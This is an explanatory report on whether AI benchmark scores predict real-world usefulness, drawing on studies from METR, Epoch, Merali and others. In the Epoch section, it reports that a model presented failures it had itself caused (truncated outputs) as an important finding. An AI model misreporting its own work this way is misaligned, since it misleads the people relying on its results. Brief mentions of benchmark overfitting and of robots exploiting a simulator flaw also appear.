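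Model rankings were very similar across benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half the differences between models on this factor.

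Zhu next removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. This drop was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set, but its size is very uncertain (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7). When Zhu counted each model once instead of every setting, the drop was 24.1 points.

Two tests of the economic benchmarks had different results. The structural test was whether they form their own factor. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variance than expected from random numbers, and only the general factor met that rule. The economic benchmarks did separate from the rest when Zhu extracted three factors anyway, but the rule, which was chosen in advance, doesn't support extracting three.

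Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81% and cut the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The improvement was small but statistically clear overall and for three of the four hidden benchmarks individually, so the results contain some structure that a single average misses.

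Zhu argues that validity claims should state which kind of test they rest on, because a benchmark can fail one kind and pass the other. But the predictive result gives little support to economic benchmarks in particular. Using three factors also improved forecasts of the eight other benchmarks, by a slightly larger margin. The advantage reversed with forecasting methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data worse. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so testing whether economic benchmarks add anything as a group would require hiding all four.

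The larger limitation is that Zhu only forecast benchmarks on the leaderboard from other benchmarks on it, so the study can't show whether any of the twelve predicts accepted work, time saved or errors avoided. EconEvals has the same limitation. Zhu's results do give buyers a reason to be careful when comparing models released months apart, because the ranking will largely follow their release dates. Comparing models from the same period avoids most of that problem.

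### When a score leaves the decision open

Even an accurate benchmark score may leave out information that someone needs to make a decision. Suppose two systems each produce 80 usable letters in a hundred. One fails by writing clumsily and the other by promising refunds that the company doesn't give. A manager might let the first system send letters unread, but not the second. Adding test questions to narrow the margin of error wouldn't help, because the score counts both kinds of failure the same way.

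Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a formal test of whether benchmark results are enough to make a decision. They group all candidates with the same results and ask whether the right action is the same for every candidate in a group. If this holds for every group, the benchmark is complete for that decision. If the right action differs within a group, no calculation based on those results can determine what to do, and evaluators have to measure something else.

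The examples come mainly from chemistry and materials science. When seven tests from Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemicals, were used to decide about an eighth, 97.9% of the groups were mixed, but following the majority in each group gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of compounds. In a materials database called JARVIS, the same approach was wrong 20.3% of the time. The share of mixed groups is therefore a poor guide to how often a decision will be wrong, and a buyer should ask for the error rate as well.

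Mansouri and Arai also tried deciding only the clear cases and measuring the rest directly. In JARVIS this cut the errors to 0.128%, but only 2.46% of the cases were clear enough to decide at once, so nearly all of the improvement came from measuring the outcome. They calculate that this approach is worthwhile if one measurement costs less than 20.7% of what a wrong decision costs. For Tox21 the limit is 1.18%, because there were few errors to prevent. The manager could do a similar calculation, and might find it worthwhile to check every letter about refunds but not every letter about opening hours.

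### Tuning a test until it predicts reality

The makers of a weak benchmark can compare it with real-world results and fix it, as Kadian and colleagues did with their simulator. Success rates, which ignore the length of the route, had a correlation of only 0.18 between the simulator and the robot. Nearly all the models reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely.

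The main cause was a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stops when it hits something. Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and the correlation for the route-based score in the table from 0.603 to 0.875. With these settings, the simulated score of Model C, which had done far worse on the real robot than in the original simulator, fell from 0.80 to 0.44.

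These figures probably overstate how well the repaired simulator predicts real performance, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models on which they report the result. Some of the improvement may be luck, and measuring how much would require testing new models. Turning off sliding is well justified physically. Removing random error is harder to justify because real robots do move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of that error was wrong. The work was still worth doing, because the robot trials took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones take less than a minute.

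More recent simulators have achieved higher correlations, at least on simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results with 752 real attempts to pick up objects and reports a correlation of 0.96. It includes fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, and those estimates are less certain. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 on general handling tasks but 0.74 across all its tasks. The second result concerns a single control model, so it shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, but not whether it would rank different models correctly.

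*A Practical Recipe* tested five control models in three simulators and on a real robot. The average rank correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. The researchers then briefly trained the models on demonstrations from the best simulator, so that unfamiliar graphics would not lower their scores, and the correlation rose to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was worse than with no training at predicting which changes, such as a new object or a different layout, would most reduce the models' performance. The models had probably begun to memorize the simulator's particular tasks.

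The same approach could work for office benchmarks. A team could compare scores with results from its own staff, find where the two differ, and change the questions or the grading. It should keep some systems out of these revisions for a final check, because anyone who tries enough versions of a test will find one that fits the systems used to revise it.

### What medicine asks of a substitute measure

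A trial of a cancer drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so medical researchers often measure something that happens sooner, such as how long the tumour takes to grow. They call this a surrogate endpoint. A buyer who relies on a benchmark score instead of months of observation is also using a surrogate, and medical researchers have decades of experience with how surrogates fail.

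In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes. Under this definition, a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome and also capture the treatment's whole effect on it. For example, if tumour response is the surrogate for survival, then once we know how a patient's tumour responded, knowing which drug the patient took should not improve our prediction of survival. Tumour response fails this condition if a drug shrinks tumours but damages the heart, even if patients with smaller tumours generally live longer. For AI, the equivalent condition is that two systems with the same score are equally useful, regardless of who made them or how they reached that score. A developer can break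 this condition by training a model on questions like those in the benchmark, which raises the score without a matching improvement in the model's work.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and a single trial rarely has enough patients to test it. Researchers therefore turned to comparing many trials, an approach called trial-level surrogacy. They calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome in each trial, then check whether the two effects are correlated across trials.

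Correlating effects can give a very different answer from correlating levels. Suppose an office has used five successive versions of its letter-writing system (the figures are invented):

| Version | Benchmark score | Usable drafts per hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 85 | 45 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 |

The correlation between the score and the number of usable drafts is 0.94. But the two upgrades that raised the score by 15 points each brought only 5 more usable drafts, while the two that raised it by 5 points each brought 15 more. The correlation between the gain in score and the gain in usable drafts is therefore −1. Every upgrade helped, but someone who used the score to decide which ones to pay for would have chosen the less useful ones.

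Trial-level results in medicine are often inconclusive. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026) examines 15 breast cancer trials to test whether the time until a patient's cancer has progressed twice can stand in for overall survival. The correlation between treatment effects on the two measures was 0.714, with a 95% interval of 0.204 to 0.893, almost as wide as the interval for ten AI models.

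*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the rule that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses for such cases. A surrogate is highly reliable if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is 0.70 or less. Any other result, including the breast cancer one, is uncertain. The article also cites a review in which only 14% of cancer drugs approved on the basis of surrogates were later shown to improve survival. Some of the others may have helped, but had no trial large enough to detect it.

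If AI evaluators adopted the German rule, they would need about 15 independent comparisons when the observed correlation is 0.95, and about 86 when it is 0.90. Testing the gain claim this way would require each comparison to be a separate experiment that assigns people to different models.

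## Having AI work judged by the people who would use it

Estimating how well scores predict an outcome takes results from dozens of systems, and a buyer may have only one or two. In a simpler test that works even for one system, the evaluator keeps the benchmark's tasks but replaces the automatic grader with the person who would accept or reject the work in practice, such as the clerk who sends the letter or the programmer who maintains the code. Among tests of what people do with AI work, this one usually takes the least work, because the tasks already exist and often the AI's answers do too. Because the task, instructions and answer stay the same, any difference between the two scores comes from the standard of judgement, which is one possible cause of a gap between scores and usefulness.

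### How to run the test

The evaluator draws tasks at random from the benchmark, or from the part of it that resembles the buyer's own work. Reviewers should see the answers that the automatic grader passed, plus a smaller sample of those it failed. Reviewing the failed answers takes extra time, but without them the evaluator can't tell whether the grader also rejects good work.

Reviewers shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, or whether a person wrote it. The evaluator therefore mixes in human work and gives everything the same format. Attempts at the same task go into different batches, so that reviewers judge each one by their usual standard instead of picking the best one.

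The human work also provides a baseline. Reviewers disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, so they will reject some work that is good enough. If clerks reject a fifth of the letters that their colleagues wrote and customers were happy with, it would be unfair to expect them to accept more than about 80% of an AI system's drafts.

For each rejection, reviewers also choose a main reason from a short list, so that a clumsy sentence doesn't count the same as a false promise of a refund.

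Suppose the office tries this with 200 letters (the figures are invented). The automatic grader passes 160 drafts, or 80%. The clerks read all 160 and would send 96 of them. They also read 20 of the 40 failed drafts and would send 2, which suggests that about 4 of the 40 were good enough. So about 100 of the 200 drafts are acceptable, or 50%. The clerks also read 50 letters without knowing that colleagues wrote them, and would send 45, or 90%. Dividing 50% by 90% gives 56%, which measures how close the system comes to a colleague. A manager planning the clerks' workload needs the 50%, because that is the share of drafts the clerks will send.

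### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR did this with SWE-bench Verified and published the results in March 2026. The benchmark contains 500 issues from 12 public software projects, and people had checked its tests to remove those that would reject a valid fix. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and these three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues.

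METR took existing attempts by five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025 from a public collection, so it didn't have to run any agents. The maintainers reviewed the 265 AI patches (changes to the code) that had passed the automatic grader and 31 that had failed. They worked on GitHub, much as they would with a real contribution, and METR did not tell them where a patch came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

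The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them. But they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches, where a maintainer's taste matters.

METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

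METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With only 47 patches, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate of 50% in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. Even with a baseline of 54%, the average gap would still be around 15 points.

The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. They may have recognised some human patches from their own projects, which would raise the baseline and make the AI patches look worse. Other choices helped the AI patches: METR removed leftover debugging files and asked maintainers not to penalise patches for lacking their own tests, although good contributions normally include them.

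To save reviewers' time, METR counted patches that failed the automatic grader as rejected. It checked this assumption using the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. The grader had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%), though with so few cases the true share could be as high as 19%. Correcting for the 3.7% made little difference to METR's results. The check still matters because OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

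Some progress is visible in the reasons for rejection but not in the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate barely rose between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mainly improved code quality. Other rejected patches had worse problems, such as breaking other parts of the program or not fixing the reported problem at all. A firm with patient reviewers might tolerate a system whose rejected patches are merely untidy, but it would have much less use for one whose patches pass the tests without fixing the bug.

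### What the gap does to the three claims

The result undermines the level claim. A 60% score on SWE-bench Verified does not establish that a model can resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. If the average gap applied to that model, its adjusted score would be about 36%.

The evidence for the gain claim is much weaker. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a real difference. In the scikit-learn project, the acceptance rate even rose faster than the score. METR calls the result suggestive, and five models are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

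The ranking claim still holds, at least for models whose scores are far apart, and METR says people may still use benchmarks to compare models. But a buyer who cares about tidy code can't rely on a small difference in scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 had 61 patches pass the automatic grader and Claude 4 Opus had 60, yet GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR's most important caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise their patches. A human contributor whose patch is rejected usually reads the maintainer's comments and tries again, and the human patches in the study had already satisfied a maintainer once. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems. The 24-point gap is the error someone would make by reading the score as a rate of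 finished work. A developer's gain from using the agent would have to be measured separately, since a patch that needs one round of comments may still save an afternoon. METR suggests that a later study could compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that projects normally run on new code, and all of them came from projects in a single benchmark. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The size of the gap may have changed, so a buyer would do better to repeat METR's method with current models than to rely on its figure.

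### Tests built from paid work

METR added human judges to a benchmark designed for automatic grading. Other benchmarks start from work that people are paid to do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Finished freelance projects | Written by experts, then made harder for AI |
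| Content | Office work in 44 occupations | Mostly design, video and other media | Banking, consulting and law |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | Experts comparing AI and human work | People comparing AI and human work | A language model with a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For a public subset of 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues showed experts from the same occupation the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The experts ranked the work and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the AI hadn't fully followed the instructions.

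The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was as good as or better than the professional's. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model scored 47.6%. The 74% in the table consists of 60% wins and 14% ties.

This result does not mean that three-quarters of office work is ready for automation, because preferring a piece of work is different from finding it acceptable. An expert may prefer the better of two reports that a client would send back, or narrowly prefer a human report over an AI one that would have been good enough. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. To learn whether the work is usable, the evaluator has to ask the expert that question too.

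The experts often disagreed, too. Two of them gave the same verdict 71% of the time, while two people choosing at random between two reports would agree half the time. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time, which makes it tolerable for estimating averages but poor for judging a single report. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend relying mainly on human experts.

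Blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed models' names from the files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, a model from the company xAI, occasionally called itself Grok. An expert with a favourite model could have guessed which work came from it. Claude Opus 4.1, a competitor's model, came top in that first comparison, so there is no obvious sign that OpenAI's models benefited.

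The appearance of the work affected its scores. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work, including by looking at images of the finished pages. The squares disappeared, and the share of comparisons the model won rose by 5 percentage points. Such faults matter to a client but are easy to fix, and a buyer who sees only the score can't tell whether a model lost because of them or because of more substantive errors.

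The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected the projects, which include product animations, musical arrangements and interior designs. Clients paid an average of $600 per project. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

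At release, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In a later statement reproduced by Human Progress, the Center for AI Safety reports 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, the highest rate it had measured, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models may not account for all of this large rise in less than eight months, because the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that gives an agent its tools and runs it step by step.

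Brand and Burnham explain that scaffolding matters because, in the first round of tests, agents had one hour for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average, and little of the relevant software was installed. One of the set-ups ran on Linux, where Photoshop isn't available, so agents had to use weaker programs. The makers later extended the time limit and installed more software. The early scores may therefore have underestimated what the models could do with proper tools. A design studio that wants to know whether an agent can help its staff should test the agent with the software the studio uses.

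The Center for AI Safety describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept, but the evaluators are only told to think like a reasonable client. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how well such judges do this, or whether they go by superficial features. A real client has money at stake and knows what the video is for. The client may also be easier to please, since a slightly worse video that arrives the same day for a tenth of the price could be the better deal.

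### Does progress on these tests track usefulness?

The tasks cover a wide range of digital work that people pay for, and they take professionals hours or days. So Brand and Burnham expect a system that gets better at them to be able to take over more such work from the people who now do it.

Brand and Burnham don't think a perfect score would mean the end of the jobs involved, because the tasks are too self-contained. In all three benchmarks, the system gets one written request and returns one finished result. It can't ask what the client meant or show a draft halfway. It also doesn't have to know the company's policies or what a colleague promised the customer last week. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply just the information the task needs, which rarely happens in an office. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant and duplicate files to make the search more realistic, though Brand and Burnham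 can't say how realistic the result is.

So they expect high-scoring models to change how people work before replacing them. Workers would hand over more of the execution and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do with coding agents. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context for GDPval tasks, and the models performed worse. That supports the worry about self-contained tasks, because in most jobs finding the context is part of the work.

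The argument is a plausible forecast, but Brand and Burnham didn't test it by comparing scores on the three benchmarks with time saved or work accepted anywhere else. Their expectation is also easy to meet, because usefulness and scores on almost any benchmark both rise as newer models appear. A buyer choosing between two current models needs to know whether the one that scores higher on GDPval is also more useful in the buyer's office.

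Some evidence from programming suggests that scores and usefulness rise together. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down and more recent ones appear to speed them up, although METR now considers the trials behind this unreliable. Since the models' benchmark scores rose over the same period, this fits what Brand and Burnham expect. But two points in time aren't enough to tell how much more useful a given rise in score makes a model.

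Individual scores can also be too high or too low. About 5% of the GDPval tasks that Brand and Burnham examined are set at a time that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a system with web access can now look up what happened. The APEX-Agents tasks were revised to make them harder for AI, so models may score lower on them than on ordinary tasks from the same jobs.

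### Judging an organisation's own work

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on its own tasks and having its staff judge the results. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the context and use tools much as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees.

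*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task if an employee had submitted it.

The two results are compatible because a report can meet most of its requirements and still be unusable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone grading the write-up for structure and clarity might have given it a good mark. Hong and colleagues add that the 65% may come disproportionately from the easier requirements, so it doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job.

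A score that counts requirements can therefore rise for a long time without changing what a manager can hand over to AI, until one more improvement makes the work acceptable. One task had already reached that point. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes the overall verdict look harsher, because every remaining task failed and this one would often have succeeded. Evaluators who remove such tasks should list them separately as work they can already hand over.

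The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, it crammed too much in, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. This is a small test by one organisation, and its staff have views about AI and about their own jobs. But METR found a similar difference with other tasks.

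### Checkable answers and useful results

METR has long measured models by their time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In the original measurements, the best models' time horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Gains on tasks with checkable answers continue, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

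Some of the new tasks have no answer that a program can check. In one, Newsroom America reports, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

In the same summary, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It's unclear how this fits with the finding that no design was useful. Clearing the bar may not require a useful design, or the finding may concern a different set of attempts. Either way, models are improving at this work but had not yet given METR's staff much they could use.

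The difference probably comes partly from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check each attempt within moments. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and experts may disagree even then. Automatically graded benchmarks therefore consist largely of the kind of work that is easiest to train for, so they can overstate how good a model is at the rest of a job.

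METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI has also reported, as Newsroom America notes, that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret that gap because the employees' tasks are both harder and less checkable.

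Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. An evaluator can rerun an automatic test on every new model, but human judges tire and change their standards, and they may expect more of AI each year. To compare this year's verdicts with last year's, the evaluator can mix some of last year's work, unlabelled, with the new. If the judges reject pieces they accepted a year ago, their standards have risen, and the new models are better than the acceptance rate suggests.

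## Testing people and AI together

A maintainer who reviews a patch or an expert who ranks two reports sees the work only after the AI has finished it. Most people instead describe a problem to the AI, read the reply, perhaps ask again, and then act on what they have read. To find out how well this works, an evaluator has to test the person and the AI together.

### How a good answer gets lost

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a headache but doesn't mention that it came on within seconds. The chatbot gives advice that is sensible for ordinary headaches but wrong for this patient. A second patient mentions this, and the chatbot lists three possible causes, but the patient settles on the most familiar one. A third gets correct advice to go to hospital but ignores it because the pain has eased. A fourth trusts a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

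A rough calculation shows how much these losses matter. Suppose people give the chatbot all the necessary facts 70% of the time, the chatbot then answers correctly 95% of the time, and people understand and follow 60% of the correct answers. If nobody succeeds in any other way, about 40% of people do the right thing (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60). The same chatbot would score 95% on a benchmark that supplies every fact and marks only the answer. Raising that score to 99% would increase the share of people who do the right thing by less than two percentage points. The chatbot could help more by asking for missing facts or explaining its answers more plainly, but neither would raise its score on such a benchmark.

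More can go wrong when the system acts for the user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies such failures. In some, users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it. An agent may also build on an early mistake over many steps without the user noticing, and return control only after it has done something consequential. A clerk can correct a draft letter that wrongly promises a refund, but not after an agent has sent it and paid the money.

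*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* reports a trial at Oxford in which Bean and colleagues compared medical chatbots working alone, members of the public using the chatbots, and people without them. They found that the chatbots' knowledge did not carry over to conversations with people.

A trial like this needs to test the chatbot alone, people using it, and people without it. The difference between the chatbot alone and people using it shows how much performance is lost when people use it. The difference between people with and without it is the uplift, the change in people's results that access to the chatbot causes. A health service that tested only the chatbot would learn neither. If it tested only people with the chatbot, it couldn't tell whether poor results came from bad help or from difficult cases.

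*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) uses the term "human uplift studies" for experiments that measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports one such study outside medicine, with beginners in biology.

### Can a language model play the user?

Recruiting people takes time, so many developers have a second language model play the user instead. They give this model a goal and some personal details, and the system being tested has to help it. This kind of test is nearly as quick to repeat as an ordinary benchmark, but its results apply to real users only if the simulated users behave like them.

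Developers often check only whether the simulated user follows its instructions. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents, two people with customer-service experience read 194 simulated conversations. They looked for mistakes by the simulated user that would make the task impossible even for a perfect agent, such as inventing identity details, and found them in only four conversations. Such mistakes therefore had little effect on the agents' scores. But real customers forget their account numbers and change their minds, and a simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly may never do either.

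*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) finds that simulated users wrote longer, more readable messages than real users, made fewer grammatical errors, and were more easily satisfied. Real users mostly wanted to find information or have something written, while simulated users often asked for analysis or guidance on methods. Tests with simulated users may therefore make a chatbot look better than it is, and may test the wrong abilities. A simulator trained on real users' messages came closer to real behaviour.

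AI agents can make some errors more often with simulated users than with real ones, though. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents left out a required output or included a wrong one more often with simulated users (31.4%) than with any group of real users (12.2% to 23.6%). They chose the right action but got its details wrong in 32.2% of cases with simulated users and in 23.2% to 45.8% with real ones, depending on the group. This rate was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so testing with a single simulated user would have hidden a large difference between groups.

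The causes of failure also differed. In conversations with real people, users were responsible for 62.2% of failures. With simulated users, agents were responsible for 48.9%, substantially more than with real people. A developer who relied on the simulation might spend months making the agent execute tasks more accurately when customers needed more help explaining what they wanted.

Simulated users can still be useful for training. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that practised with simulated users and learned ways of interacting that also worked with people. In the experiment with people, participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect that the simulation's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said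 enough.

An evaluator can check a user simulator against real people, as with any other benchmark, but should compare the reasons for failure as well as the rankings. If simulated users raised every system's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. It will probably change if some systems are good at questioning a confused customer and others work well only with clear requests.

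### Giving people models with different scores

A trial of one system can show whether it helps, but not whether a system with a higher score would help more. To test this directly, the evaluator randomly assigns people to models with different scores and gives everyone the same tasks. If people chose their own models, the most skilled might choose the newest one, or people might save it for their hardest work. Random assignment makes the groups similar, apart from chance differences.

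*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with 243 programmers and seven language models, which either completed code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models included two sizes of CodeLlama and versions of GPT-3.5, and one group of programmers worked without AI, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024). Models with better benchmark results made the programmers more productive, but the differences in productivity were not proportional to the differences in score. This was true of both code completion and chat, so the study supports the ranking claim and counts against the gain claim. The models are now very old, and the result may not hold for agents that write whole programs.

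*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested 13 models with 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks. Merali compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, rather than by benchmark score. For each tenfold increase in compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so an agency that employs only experts might gain much less than average from a better model.

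Merali then ran a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025). Each participant worked with one of 13 models or without AI. The tasks, which included revising a financial report and analysing an experiment, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if an experienced professional rated their work at least 5 out of 7.

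Merali also had the models do some of the tasks alone, and the same kind of expert graded the results. These were tasks of analysis and writing that needed no other software:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| People with AI, all models together | 4.34 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | About 5 to 6 |

When the models worked alone, ten times the training compute raised the average grade by about half a point. When people used the models, the grade stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they had. People improved the weak models' work and made the strong models' work worse.

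This result counts against the gain claim. A model's grade when working alone is in effect a benchmark score, and here the benchmark has the same tasks and marking standard as the outcome. Few real benchmarks are so close to the work they are supposed to predict. Yet a buyer who used these scores to predict the quality of people's work would have expected a large improvement from the strongest models and got none.

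Merali's explanation is that people can improve only drafts near their own level, and that they lower the quality of better drafts towards that level. People may also have given the models incomplete instructions, which would make the drafts worse before any editing began. An evaluator can separate these explanations by saving the conversations and grading the model's last reply as well as the finished work. A poor reply means the instructions were the problem, whereas if the reply was good, people made it worse when they edited it. These problems need different remedies, since training people to write better instructions won't stop them from making good drafts worse.

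People seemed to work faster with better models, taking about 8% less time on a task for each year of model progress, measured by release date. But Merali gave the group without AI a release date of November 2022, so part of this trend may come from having a chatbot at all rather than from having a newer one. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. For tasks that required other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet program and emailing it, the saving was 4.8% per year and not statistically significant. Participants had only a text chatbot with few tools, so current agents might do much better on these tasks.

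Merali uses the 8% trend to forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. This forecast depends on the trend continuing and on results from tasks of less than an hour being a reasonable guide to results from projects that last for weeks.

### Drawing the curve

A graph of the results from such an experiment has one point per model, with the model's benchmark score on the horizontal axis and the average outcome for its users on the vertical axis. If the gain claim holds, the points lie on a straight line, apart from random variation.

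Suppose a large office randomly assigns 120 clerks to four models, 30 to each, and has every clerk answer the same letters. Colleagues who don't know which model each clerk used decide which replies are acceptable. The figures are invented.

| Model | Benchmark score | Acceptable letters per clerk per hour | Extra letters for each 10 points of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 6.0 | – |
| Q | 60% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
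| R | 80% | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| S | 90% | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The last column is the slope of the curve, the rise in the outcome divided by the rise in the score since the previous model. It falls from 1.0 to 0.2, so each additional point of score adds less to the outcome. Even so, the correlation between score and outcome is 0.97. A straight line fitted to the four data points gives 0.64 extra letters for every 10 points of score, more than three times what the clerks gained between R and S.

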